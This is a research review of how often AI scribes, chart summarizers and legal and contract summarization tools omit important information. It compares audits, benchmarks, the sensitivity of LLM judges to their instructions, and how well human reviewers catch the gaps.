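A randomized trial can capture both effects, and UCLA has completed one that tested Epic's chart summary tool. The trial followed 284 outpatient clinicians in 42 specialties for 90 days in early 2026, with half of them assigned to the tool. Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) reports that the tool cut clinicians' ratings of their workload by 27.4 points on a 400-point scale and slightly reduced burnout, but saved only 1.2 seconds per charting encounter. Of the clinicians who used the tool, 57.1% raised concerns about inaccurate information or the tool's limitations, but this figure doesn't separate omissions from other problems.

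Clinicians also interacted with only 14.2% of the 74,474 summaries the tool generated, or about 10,600. That share fell from 21.5% in the first month to 10.5% in the third. An omission can't mislead anyone if nobody reads the summary, so Epic's total of 16 million summaries a month is a poor guide to how many patients are at risk. UCLA's registered outcomes don't include a count of omissions or a measure of injury to patients.

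A rough calculation shows how big a study of actual harm would have to be. In San Francisco, reviewers found five omissions per 100 model-written summaries that could cause permanent harm. If one in a hundred of these omissions did, one patient would be injured for every 2,000 summaries. To expect ten cases, researchers would need about 20,000 summaries that someone had read and relied on, about twice as many as the clinicians at UCLA used.

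## Omissions in AI scribe notes of consultations

An AI scribe works from a single conversation, so anyone with the recording can check the scribe's note against its whole source. This makes omissions easier to count than in a chart summary, which may draw on hundreds of notes. Several teams have audited scribes this way, mostly with simulated patients, and most found more missing content than invented content. Their omission figures range from 3.45% to 86.3%, largely because they counted different things.

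### Omissions per sentence

Asgari and colleagues report the lowest figure. In each of 18 experiments, a model wrote notes from 25 transcripts of mock primary care consultations. Two doctors from a pool of 50 checked each note against its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The 1,712 omissions mentioned earlier were 3.45% of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts. The doctors also marked 191 of the 12,999 sentences in the notes (1.47%) as unsupported by the transcript.

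Comparing these two percentages is misleading because they have different denominators. The transcripts contain nearly four times as many sentences as the notes, and many sentences in any consultation are greetings or repetition that nobody would want in a note. The doctors found 3.8 omissions and 0.4 unsupported sentences per note, so omissions were nine times as common, although the percentage for omissions is only a little over twice the other. Among major faults the difference was smaller, with 286 omissions and 84 unsupported sentences.

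The number of omissions also depended heavily on the prompt. One early prompt led to 138 omissions, 24 of them major, in 25 notes. A later prompt that described each section more fully and asked for all important negative findings reduced the total to 84, including 10 major ones. In another experiment, the model first broke the transcript into separate facts and then wrote the note from them, and omissions rose to 235, including 47 major ones.

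Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, class this study as vendor-affiliated. That is a reason to be cautious about the study's conclusion that better prompts reduced the rate of major errors below published rates for human note-takers, especially because those published rates came from other studies with their own reviewers.

### Omissions as a share of errors

Three other audits divide omissions by the total number of errors, which gives much higher figures. In *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024) staged 14 visits with trained actors and listed the facts that each note should contain. ChatGPT-4 then wrote each note three times from the transcript and a one-line prompt. The notes averaged 23.6 errors, of which 86.3% were omissions. One note on a patient with pneumonia left out the recommendation to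 admit the patient. Only 53% of the required facts were correct in all three versions, so a doctor could not predict where the gaps would be. However, the study tested an old model with a minimal prompt, not a scribe that clinics had bought.

Members of the same team later played the recordings to four commercial scribes and a free one, and scored the notes against the same lists. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) reports that 26.3% of the required facts were missing or wrong, and that omissions made up 76.3% of the errors. The free scribe omitted or misstated 46% of the facts, compared with 17% to 23% for the commercial ones.

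Scribes can also lose information when software turns speech into text, before the language model starts to write. The four commercial scribes' transcripts averaged 13.9 errors per visit, but only about a fifth of these affected the note. So most of the faults in the notes must have arisen later, when the model selected and worded the facts.

Two clinicians on the team judged that 13 of the errors could cause severe harm or death, and nine of the 13 involved omissions. Two scribes left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy. The only error they thought could be fatal concerned a patient with pneumonia and sepsis. The doctor had decided to admit the patient immediately and start a named antibiotic, but according to the note, the doctor would consider admission and would give antibiotics only after confirming an infection.

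In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), junior doctors read 11 scripts aloud to two commercial products while a researcher played the patient. The doctors then found 127 errors in the 44 draft notes. Omissions were 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. The first product did omit more (55 omissions to the second's 33), but the second also had 15 cases of irrelevant or misplaced text, which lowered its omission share. If a scribe stopped making every other kind of error, omissions would rise to 100% of its errors even if it omitted no more than before.

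*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024, in which physicians rated 356 AI drafts of notes on their own patients. They reported omissions in 64 drafts (18%) and fabrications in 41 (11.5%). They thought seven of the omissions and nine of the fabrications could cause serious harm if uncorrected, so a fabrication was more likely than an omission to be rated as potentially serious.

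The next table converts the published totals into the same two units. Some figures are approximate because the studies reported averages.

| Study | Notes | Omissions per note | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernberg and colleagues | 42 | about 20 | 86% |
| Anderson and colleagues | 70 | about 13 | 76% |
| Asgari and colleagues | 450 | 3.8 | 90% |
| Biro and colleagues, first product | 22 | 2.5 | 83% |
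| Biro and colleagues, second product | 22 | 1.5 | 54% |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 | at least 0.18 | 45% |

The study with the lowest published percentage, 3.45%, has the highest omission share when all the studies' figures are converted to the same unit. Omissions per note vary about a hundredfold, far more than the shares do. Differences between the scribes probably explain some of this, but the reviewers' methods also differed in a way that fits the pattern. The reviewers who found the most omissions worked from lists averaging around 60 facts per visit. Biro's junior doctors had no list, but had just read the script aloud. Taylor's physicians judged from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, whether the draft lacked anything they would have included, so they could not report missing details that they had forgotten.

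Omissions are not always the most common error. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026) tested a scribe that used video as well as sound to record simulated medication histories. It made 46 errors in 2,160 items, and only 10 were omissions. The other 36 included a prawn allergy recorded as "nil known", which another team might reasonably have classed as an omission.

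### Scribes compared with clinicians

A Veterans Health Administration team led by Ashok Reddy published a comparison in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026 that, unlike these audits, had clinicians write notes on the same visits as the AI scribes. According to University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, including pharmacists and nurses, produced notes from recordings of five standardized primary care visits. Thirty raters then scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them.

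Epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) reports that clinicians' notes scored higher than AI scribes' notes on all five visits. The gap was widest for a patient with back pain whose recording had background noise, where clinicians averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the scribes 20.3. For a patient with chest pain, the scores were 42.2 and 34.8. The scribes' weakest areas included thoroughness, organization and usefulness.

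Low thoroughness ratings suggest missing content, but the raters did not count omissions. Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, found omissions from all six primary care scribes they tested and still rated every scribe's medical notes good or excellent. The rating scale's reliability is also doubtful. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 test of its original version, in which two ratings of the same emergency department notes were almost uncorrelated.

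The clinicians in the Annals study also wrote their notes from recordings, for research, and may have been more careful than they would be between appointments. Doctors' notes had omissions long before AI scribes existed. *An intelligent listening framework for capturing encounter notes from a doctor-patient dialog* cites a 1975 comparison of 51 taped visits to a pediatric clinic with the doctors' records. The records lacked 12% of the allergies and 51% of the causes of illness mentioned in the conversations. Researchers would have to compare patients' outcomes with and without scribes to find out whether scribes make patients safer or less safe. In *AI Scribes*, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) call the safety of scribes an urgent unanswered question.

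### A census of three commercial scribes

The most detailed audit is by Fox and colleagues, published in August 2026. They work at Composo, the evaluation company mentioned earlier. They did not use its commercial products in the audit, but a finding that scribes need independent evaluation suits its business. They released their prompts, results and code, but not the scribes' notes or the vendors' names.

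The team ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. Of the consultations, 57 were recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American visits, and the team wrote the other 40. The scribes had no access to a patient record.

Language models did most of the checking. Claude Opus 5 went through every note twelve times, looking for a different kind of error on each of the first eleven passes and for any other errors on the twelfth. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each tried to refute each of these, using the full note and transcript, and a third model decided when they disagreed. The models upheld 618. Because several passes could catch the same mistake, the 618 represent roughly 265 distinct errors.

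Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%) had at least one remaining finding. These findings include invented names, sexes and dates, some of which a scribe connected to the patient's record would not have needed to invent. Without those findings, the figure is 24.8%. The share of notes with a finding ranged from 21% to 42% across products, but the team chose not to rank them. One product received transcripts, while the others received audio.

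The largest group, with 111 findings from 33 consultations, concerned allergies and medication. In one consultation, the clinician asked about allergies and prescribed a drug, but the note omitted the patient's answer. In another, the clinician told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note gave the dose as 500 mg. Some errors in this group were fabrications. When a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to the allergy question, one scribe recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

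In another 53 findings, the note left out a diagnosis that the clinician had stated aloud. In one case, the clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note contained the advice and no diagnosis. All 53 came from one product and occurred with both of its note templates, so the cause is probably how that product structures its notes.

### Why omissions were only 23% of the findings

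Omissions made up 143 of the 618 findings (23.1%), well below the 54% to 86% in the audits by Biro, Anderson and Kernberg. One reason is that the team counted some findings as wrong output even though the note had left out the clinician's qualifier. For example, a clinician said that sudden weight gain called for urgent contact, but the note only mentioned booking a routine appointment. Other notes recorded planned tests as done, including an electrocardiogram that the patient still had to arrange.

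The panel was also much less likely to uphold omissions than fabrications. It accepted 6.1% of the 1,284 possible errors from the pass that looked for omissions, compared with 24.6% of the proposed fabrications. People can often disagree about whether a missing fact belonged in the note, and the panel was told to reject anything debatable. If it had accepted 24.6% of the possible errors from the omissions pass, it would have upheld about 315 instead of 78, and omissions would have made up about 44% of all findings.

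The panel could also reject an omission if the fact appeared anywhere else in the note. A second review of 40 rejected omissions found that ten had been rejected for this reason. Under this rule, an allergy mentioned only in a paragraph about the patient's holiday would not count as omitted, although a doctor who checks only the allergy section would miss it. Some other annotation schemes count a fact as missing if it isn't in the right section.

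Two clinicians checked samples of the results without knowing which ones the panel had upheld. Sebastian Fox, the lead author and a physician, agreed with 20 of 21 upheld findings. A clinician from outside the study agreed with 12 of 12. This suggests that few of the 618 findings are false. But the samples also included 13 possible errors that the panel had rejected despite rating them important, and the clinicians considered all 13 genuine. Either the panel was too strict or the clinicians tended to agree with whatever they were shown. The checks can't show which, because the clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items between them.

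### The same errors under strict and lenient instructions

To measure how much the panel's strictness affected the results, the team had Claude Opus 5 judge 1,295 possible errors from 115 of the notes, all of which the panel had already judged. The evidence and settings were the same, but the instructions were different. The original instructions were to refute an error "if at all defensible" and to reject it when uncertain. The new ones were to accept anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

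| Judge and instructions | Errors accepted, of 1,295 | Notes with at least one | Omissions as a share of accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 121 (9.3%) | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 230 (17.8%) | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| Full panel, strict | 134 (10.3%) | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 1,023 (79.0%) | 96.5% | 28.2% |

Changing the instructions raised the number of errors that Claude Opus 5 accepted from 121 to 1,023, including all of the original 121. The choice of model mattered less, but GPT-5.5 with the strict instructions still found errors in twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 did.

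The same 115 notes could be reported as containing errors in 28% of cases or in 97%, depending on the model used as a judge and the instructions it is given. A vendor that advertises 28% therefore may not be safer than a competitor that reports 97%. Requiring both vendors to use strict instructions would not make the comparison fair, because with different models as judges, one could still report 28% and the other 55%.

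The effect on omissions alone is just as large. Multiplying the shares in the table by the number of accepted errors gives 27 omissions (0.23 per note) under the strict instructions and about 290 (2.5 per note) under the lenient ones, although both totals count some omissions more than once. The lenient rate equals the one for Biro's first product, so a difference in strictness could alone explain the gap between the two audits. But the audits also used different products and consultations, so this doesn't prove that strictness was the cause.

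This also weakens the only published figure that seems to agree with the census. The panel found at least one omission in 15.4% of all 565 notes, close to the 18% of drafts in which Taylor's physicians reported one. A panel with somewhat more lenient instructions would have found omissions in more of the same notes, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

Neither set of instructions gives the true error rate. The lenient total includes faults too trivial for any reader to act on, while the strict one leaves out faults that both clinicians thought were real. The experiment also covers only the second half of the process, so it can't show how many errors Claude Opus 5 missed when it first searched the notes. A companion experiment by the same team found that language models are poor at noticing missing content.

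Results from vendors' own researchers also vary with how they define an error. Fox and colleagues cite one vendor team whose model flagged hallucinations in 35.2% of notes, or 9.1% once the team treated reasonable clinical inferences as supported. Another vendor advertised that its scribe captured 90.2% of the relevant information, but the vendor's scoring counted missing information as a defect only when the omission was major or critical.

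### Error rates in procurement

Buyers have to choose between scribes using such figures, and the clinicians who sign the notes may later have to answer for those notes in a malpractice case. Ontario's procurement agency ran its own test before approving 20 vendors for the province's health-care providers. It sent each vendor the same two simulated consultations, and medical professionals reviewed the notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined the reviewers' comments and found that nine of the 20 scribes had invented information, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned, and 12 had recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.

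Seventeen of the 20 approved scribes missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both. A chart in the audit gives only the lower number, so a reader who saw only the chart would think that 30% of the scribes had this problem rather than 85%.

The test may also have made the scribes look more accurate than they were. Vendors ran the recordings through their own systems, and although they had to attest that they hadn't edited the notes, nothing prevented them from making several attempts and submitting the best. The results had little influence on which vendors won approval. Accuracy counted for 4% of the total score, compared with 30% for having a presence in Ontario, and a vendor could score zero for accuracy and still qualify.

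## Omissions in summaries of court files, asylum interviews and contracts

Doctors have compared hundreds of AI summaries with the original medical records and rated how much harm the omissions could cause. The evidence on legal summaries is more limited, and almost none of it includes the ratings of potential harm that are routine in the medical studies. The fullest study of court files compares AI summaries with experts' summaries rather than with the files themselves. The UK Home Office has published figures for asylum interviews, but they combine missing information with mistakes. Research on contracts has mostly tested whether models can find or draft a clause, rather than how well they summarize a contract.

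### How GAVEL scores a lawsuit summary

GAVEL compares each AI summary of a civil rights lawsuit with a legal expert's summary of the same case. Its checklist has 26 items in nine groups. Some items are simple, such as the filing date and the judge's name. Others cover the legal basis of the claims, the court's rulings, appeals and related cases. Five items concern settlements: the terms, the date, the duration, whether the court can enforce the agreement, and any disputes about enforcing it.

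A language model extracts the values for each item from both summaries and matches them. Dou and colleagues found that 76% of items had more than one value, so the model has to work with lists. A case may have four defendants and six rulings, for example. For an item with a single value, the match scores 1 if the summaries agree, 0.5 if one value contains the other, and 0 if they differ. Dou and colleagues then pool all the values to calculate precision and recall.

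An item with more values has a larger effect on recall, regardless of its importance. Suppose an expert's summary gives a filing date, four parties and five settlement terms, or ten values in all. An AI summary that includes the date and the parties but omits the settlement has a recall of 50%. If the expert had described the settlement as a single term, the same omission would leave recall at 83%.

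A true statement in the AI summary lowers its precision here if the expert chose to leave that fact out, so a precision of 67% does not mean that a third of the summary is fabricated.

The overall GAVEL score adds facts outside the checklist and writing style:

overall score = 0.9 × [(1 − r) × checklist score + r × score for other facts] + 0.1 × style score

In this formula, r is the share of the expert's text that the checklist doesn't cover, on average 11%.

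The grading is imperfect. When Dou and colleagues had people extract the checklist values from long expert summaries, the annotators' lists matched each other with an F1 of 83.6, while the best open model's lists matched the annotators' with an F1 of 69.2. A complete summary worded differently from the expert's would therefore probably score well below 100. This makes the scores more useful for comparing models than for estimating how much of a case a summary conveys. They also don't measure how much experts omit, which would require a lawyer baseline like the one the evaluation company Vals AI has published.

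### What the models left out of lawsuits

Dou and colleagues chose 100 lawsuits, 20 at each of five lengths from about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. They preferred recent cases to reduce the chance that models had seen the expert summaries in training, and 83 of the 100 were filed in 2025. Twelve models each summarized every case, using a prompt that defined all 26 items the summary should contain.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best checklist score, with a precision of 66.6% and a recall of 55.3%. Ten of the 12 models had higher precision than recall. The other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, had the highest recall, conveying 59.3% and 58.1% of what the experts had included, but they also included more material that the experts had not.

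The next table compares the shortest cases with the longest. In each cell, the first number is for cases of about 32,000 tokens and the second for cases of about 512,000.

| Author of summary | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.4 → 68.1 | 63.6 → 47.9 | 405 → 560 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.9 → 59.9 | 64.6 → 50.7 | 543 → 536 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 59.8 → 69.1 | 62.1 → 41.9 | 537 → 567 |
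| GPT-4.1 | 60.9 → 62.0 | 57.5 → 39.8 | 584 → 767 |
| GPT-5 | 46.8 → 63.1 | 62.6 → 50.7 | 960 → 840 |
| Legal experts | – | – | 470 → 1,339 |

All five models had lower recall on the longest cases, meaning they omitted a larger share of the checklist information, although their precision was higher. Dou and colleagues call GPT-5 an outlier because its combined checklist score rose slightly, from 52.6 to 55.4. That rise came entirely from higher precision, while its recall fell by 12 points.

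The summaries' length probably explains much of the decline. The experts wrote nearly three times as much about the longest cases as about the shortest, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote slightly less. The AI discharge summaries in the Dutch hospital study had the same fault. Truncation may also have worsened the results for Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, which could not process the longest files whole, but it can't explain the results for GPT-4.1 and the two Gemini models, which accept a million tokens.

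Summaries usually included facts that appear throughout a case file. Gemini 2.5 Pro's matching score was 0.97 out of 1 for the filing date and 0.80 for the judge's name. The five best models did worst on related cases, settlements and court-appointed monitors, with scores below 0.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro's three lowest scores, all 0.12 or lower, were for settlement items. Someone reading about past lawsuits to estimate what a new one might be worth would therefore miss settlement details, the most useful information for that purpose.

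Most of these lawsuits were still going on and only eight of the 100 had settlement terms to report, so the figures for settlements are rough. Dou and colleagues also note that settlements usually appear near the end of the documents and are mentioned less often than other details, such as the parties. The test can't separate the effects of position and rarity.

In 78% of cases, the experts' summaries also included facts that were not on the checklist, an average of 6.8 per summary. The models' summaries overlapped very little with the experts' on these facts, and the best score, GPT-4.1's, was 17.3 out of 100. The models did much better on facts listed for them in advance.

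### Reading the file in pieces

Dou and colleagues also tested whether models could find the missing information by reading each case one chunk at a time. They split each case into chunks of 16,000 tokens and put them in date order. For each checklist item, a model listed any values it found in the first chunk, then updated the list after each later chunk.

The method's recall was on average 28.2 points higher than that of the five best models' summaries. The gain was 45.9 points for related cases and 36.6 for settlements, but only 13.9 for basic facts such as the filing date, which the summaries had mostly included. Dou and colleagues used fairly small open models for this method, so a more capable model doesn't explain the gain. The information was in the files, and the summarizing models had either missed it or left it out.

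With this method, wrong values tended to stay on a list once they were added, and the lists contained many values that the experts had left out. In a separate comparison, the best version of chunk-by-chunk reading had an F1 score of 38.8, compared with 46.9 for GPT-4.1 when it read the whole file at once for each item. The gain in recall is also partly due to format, because a list can grow as needed while a summary has to stay readable.

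Dou and colleagues suggest that a model could compile such a checklist and then write the summary from it, but they have not tested this. A similar method increased omissions in the consultation notes that Asgari and colleagues tested.

All 12 models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The change in recall would be the most informative result, because a model could raise its overall score through precision alone, as GPT-5 did on the longest cases.

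### Judgments with an essential part removed

*TriBench-Ko* includes a newer model, GPT-5.4, but does not test how well models write summaries. Each model receives a legal text, such as a Korean court decision, and a prepared statement about it, such as a summary, and answers whether the statement is correct. To test whether models notice omissions, the benchmark uses correct statements from which one or more legally essential elements have been removed. Three Korean attorneys reviewed all the items and their labels.

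Scores run from 0 to 1, and guessing would score about 0.5 if half the statements were correct. GPT-5.4 scored 0.933 on statements testing for fabrications and 0.533 on those testing for omissions. The 13 models averaged 0.450 on omissions, and the best, a Korean model called kt-midm-2.0-base-instruct, scored 0.614.

These scores cover three other tasks as well as summarization. Models did worst, averaging 0.293, on the task of detecting that a list of relevant precedents was incomplete. Answers were limited to 64 tokens, which left the models almost no room to reason about a long decision first. A higher limit might have let them detect more gaps.

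In one of the decisions, the Supreme Court of Korea held that a mortgage contract was void because a party to it had lacked the capacity to make decisions. It rejected the appeal court's reasoning and sent the case back. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted a summary that correctly described the contract as void but left out the Supreme Court's rebuttal of the appeal court, the evidence about the party's capacity, and a note that the plaintiff's filing was still procedurally valid.

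A reader who wanted only the outcome would lose little, but a lawyer with a similar case would need to know what evidence had persuaded the court, and couldn't tell from the summary that this was missing. The example suggests that a model may be a poor check on another model's work, though it doesn't show that Qwen3.5-9B would have written such a summary itself.

### Summaries for one side of a case

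The facts that matter in a judgment can depend on whom the reader represents. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, 2025) tested whether models change what they include in a summary to suit the reader's side. OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B each wrote four summaries of each of 200 Swiss Federal Supreme Court decisions, half in criminal law and half in private law. One prompt mentioned no role, another told the model that it was a judge, and the other two assigned it to opposite sides of the case.

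Other models then listed the facts in each decision and checked which ones each summary contained. Summaries for defense lawyers, and for lawyers on either side of a private dispute, included fewer facts than those for judges or for no particular reader. The defense summaries by o1 averaged 670 words, about twice the length of its summaries of the same cases for no particular reader, so lack of space was not the reason. Three annotators with Swiss legal training read summaries of ten of the cases and saw the same pattern.

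Much of this may come from the instructions rather than the role. The prompt for judges specified an impartial summary that began with the facts. The prompt for defense lawyers called for arguments in the client's favor, facts that supported them, and replies to likely counterarguments. A model following the defense prompt would naturally leave out some inconvenient facts. The experiment shows the effect of requesting a partisan summary, which some lawyers will want to do. Cho and colleagues expect that models will also infer a user's role from earlier conversations and adjust their summaries without being asked, but they did not test this.

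The results are mixed on how one-sided the omissions were. One measure is the share of favorable facts that a summary includes minus the share of unfavorable facts it includes. The difference was about 1 or 4 percentage points for defense summaries, depending on which model judged them, and about 5 points for summaries with no assigned role. By this measure, the defense summaries were no more slanted toward the defense than the neutral ones.

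The human annotators disagreed, judging all of o1's defense summaries favorable to the defense, compared with fewer than a fifth of its summaries for prosecutors. They read only five criminal cases, but the gap is large. One possible explanation is that the slant came mainly from the arguments and emphasis, and less from missing facts.

An earlier test in the same study suggests that the reader's role is a minor cause of omissions overall. Another model rated o1's summaries from 0 to 10 for bias, based on the legal points they left out compared with summaries on a Swiss law blog. Summaries for judges averaged 6.5, and those for defense lawyers and private lawyers averaged only about half a point higher.

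### Asylum interviews

The Home Office tested its tool for summarizing asylum interviews in two eight-week pilots in 2024, with 60 caseworkers in the first and 45 in the second. Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or lacked information. The Home Office did not say how many had each fault or how serious the faults were, so the 9% is not an omission rate.

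The evaluation also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries they received. This figure appears to come from a survey with 26 responses, so it would represent six people. In the same survey, 11 respondents (42%) thought the summary gave them the right amount of information.

Caseworkers with a summary reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than colleagues without one. Reviewers found similar quality in a sample of decisions from both groups and attributed none of the faulty ones to the tool. But the specialists had already taken out the worst summaries, so the pilot couldn't show what happens when a caseworker relies on a summary with a serious gap.

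On 20 April 2026, the Home Office minister Alex Norris repeated the 9% and 23% figures in a parliamentary answer about error rates, published by Parallel Parliament, and said the tool was not yet in operational use. It became operational a week later. Another member had asked how the department would prevent caseworkers from receiving summaries with missing information. In his reply, also published by Parallel Parliament, Norris cited the duty to read all the evidence and regular checks on the quality of interviews and decisions. Plans for evaluating the tool in use were still being drawn up. Norris did not mention having specialists read every summary first, as they had in the pilot.

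More recent figures come from *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 by Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organization that wants the Home Office to suspend the tool. The group reports that Home Office experts checked about 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. According to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, the experts sampled 203 summaries, 22% of which failed a first assessment, and 30 of the 56 summaries they examined at a second stage failed.

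It is unclear how the two stages fit together. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports 45 first-stage failures. If the 56 second-stage failures came from the same sample, at least 11 of them had not failed the first time. The share that failed at either stage could then be from 22% to 37%, depending on how many summaries failed both.

Even the lower figure is more than twice the pilot's 9%. If the experts chose the 203 at random, the difference is too large to be due to chance. But the Home Office has not published its marking form, and stricter marking could have produced the same difference as worse summaries. The new figures also don't separate omissions from errors.

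Asylum claimants can correct the interview record but never see the summary, as Illingworth points out, so the people who know best what was said can't check the summary for omissions. Lawyers advising Open Rights Group have questioned whether the tool is lawful, partly because claimants don't see the summary. The tool's prompt is also unpublished, so outside researchers can't easily test the tool.

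Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) quotes a Home Office spokesperson as saying that the department has committed to publishing updated evaluations. The independent inspector of borders and immigration has also asked Open Rights Group for information about the tools while choosing its topics for next year. To show how risky the omissions are, a new evaluation would have to count them separately and record whether each missing fact was relevant to the asylum claim.

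### A contract summary that loses the exception

In a hypothetical software contract, clause 11 limits the supplier's total liability to the fees paid in the previous twelve months, which come to $400,000. Clause 19, eight pages later, exempts breaches of confidentiality from that limit. The AI summary's only sentence on the subject is "The supplier's liability is capped at twelve months' fees." A customer relying on it could wrongly conclude that $400,000 is the most it can recover for a confidentiality breach.

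The supplier then leaks the customer's data, which costs the customer $3 million. A manager who has read only the summary thinks the claim is worth $400,000 at most and accepts an offer of $350,000. But clause 19 lifts the cap, so the customer could have claimed the full $3 million. The same summary could also hurt the supplier, whose managers might buy too little insurance.

The closest evidence on how often models miss such clauses comes from extraction, in which a model quotes the part of a contract that answers a question. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 4,128 questions about 102 real contracts. The questions covered 41 topics, such as renewal terms, audit rights and caps on liability. About 30% of the questions had an answer in the contract. For the rest, the correct response was "no related clause."

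The table shows two kinds of failure on the questions that had an answer. Liu and colleagues report the first directly. The second is based on recall, which can be calculated from their F1 and F2 scores because the two scores weight precision and recall differently.

| Model | Wrongly answered "no related clause" | Failed to quote the full passage, for any reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 1.1% | about 30% |
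| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.5% | about 38% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.1% | about 31% |
| Qwen3 8B, compressed version (AWQ) | 30.6% | about 65% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0% | about 69% |

A false answer of "no related clause" is especially dangerous because it gives the reader no text to check, but it made up a small share of the leading commercial models' failures. GPT-4.1 gave this false answer to 7% of the questions and failed to quote the full passage for another 24%. Some of those incomplete answers may be trivial, such as a missing opening phrase, but others could be quotations that stop just before an exception, and the published scores don't distinguish between the two.

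Gemma 3 4B's perfect score in the first column is misleading. The model never denied that a clause existed, but it quoted something for nearly every question, including those the contract did not answer. Its precision, calculated in the same way, was only about 14%, so a lawyer using it would have to read through a lot of irrelevant text.

Liu and colleagues also compared two of the models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 3 12B, topic by topic. GPT-4.1 mini scored around 0.9 out of 1 for finding which state's or country's law governs a contract, but both models scored close to zero for "uncapped liability." This topic covers clauses that lift a cap for a particular kind of breach, such as clause 19 in the invented contract. Such clauses are rare, so the scores are based on few examples and are uncertain, but they suggest that models can have trouble with exceptions even when asked about them.

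A model that finds a clause in an extraction test may still leave it out of a summary, because an extraction question specifies what to look for, while a model summarizing a contract has to select which clauses to mention. The models tested in *ContractEval* also date from around mid-2025, so current models could have lower failure rates.

A contract drafted by a model, unlike a summary, has no source record to compare it with. Narayanan and Singh (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, had four small, inexpensive models draft 22 kinds of clause. A panel of other models rated 59% of the 8,956 drafts as ambiguous, risky or potentially unenforceable. GPT-5.4 Nano, the best of the four, wrote a liability clause that capped the provider's liability at the fees paid, with no exception for fraud, breach of confidentiality or infringement of intellectual property.

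That clause resembles the faulty summary of the invented contract, but here the contract itself lacks the exceptions. A reader would notice the problem only if they knew that contracts of this kind usually contain these exceptions.

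## Whether human reviewers notice what is missing

Hospitals, law firms and government departments rely on a reviewer, such as the doctor who signs an AI scribe's note, to check an AI summary before anyone acts on it. To catch an omission, the reviewer has to know what the summary should have contained, either from memory or from the source record.

### Memory and rereading

The pregnancy records that Xiang and colleagues used averaged about 31,000 tokens, or roughly 23,000 words. Rereading a record of that length would take about an hour and a half at 250 words a minute, and a doctor with that much time would have little need for a summary.

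A clinician who was in the room can check a draft against memory. If a patient mentioned an aspirin allergy ten minutes ago and the draft leaves it out, the clinician may well notice. But memory fades, and clinicians can't report omissions they don't notice. This limits the pilot by Taylor and colleagues. It also limits a randomized trial of two scribes, cited by Fox and colleagues, that covered 48,349 visits and counted errors by surveying clinicians.

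A doctor reading a summary of a stranger's chart has no memory of the case to check it against. Sometimes the summary contains a clue that something is missing, such as a blood thinner with no diagnosis to explain it, but a missing penicillin allergy leaves none.

Lawyers are in a similar position. In the invented software contract, the lawyer who negotiated the exception for confidentiality breaches would probably notice that the summary left it out, but a manager who joined the company last month would not. A lawyer who is new to the file but used to software contracts falls somewhere in between, because they know that liability caps usually have exceptions and might look for them. This ranking is an inference from the nature of the task, not an experimental result.

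### Errors planted in patient messages

Biro and colleagues directly tested whether doctors catch errors in AI drafts. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians corrected them before "sending" the replies. On average, physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Each was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four.

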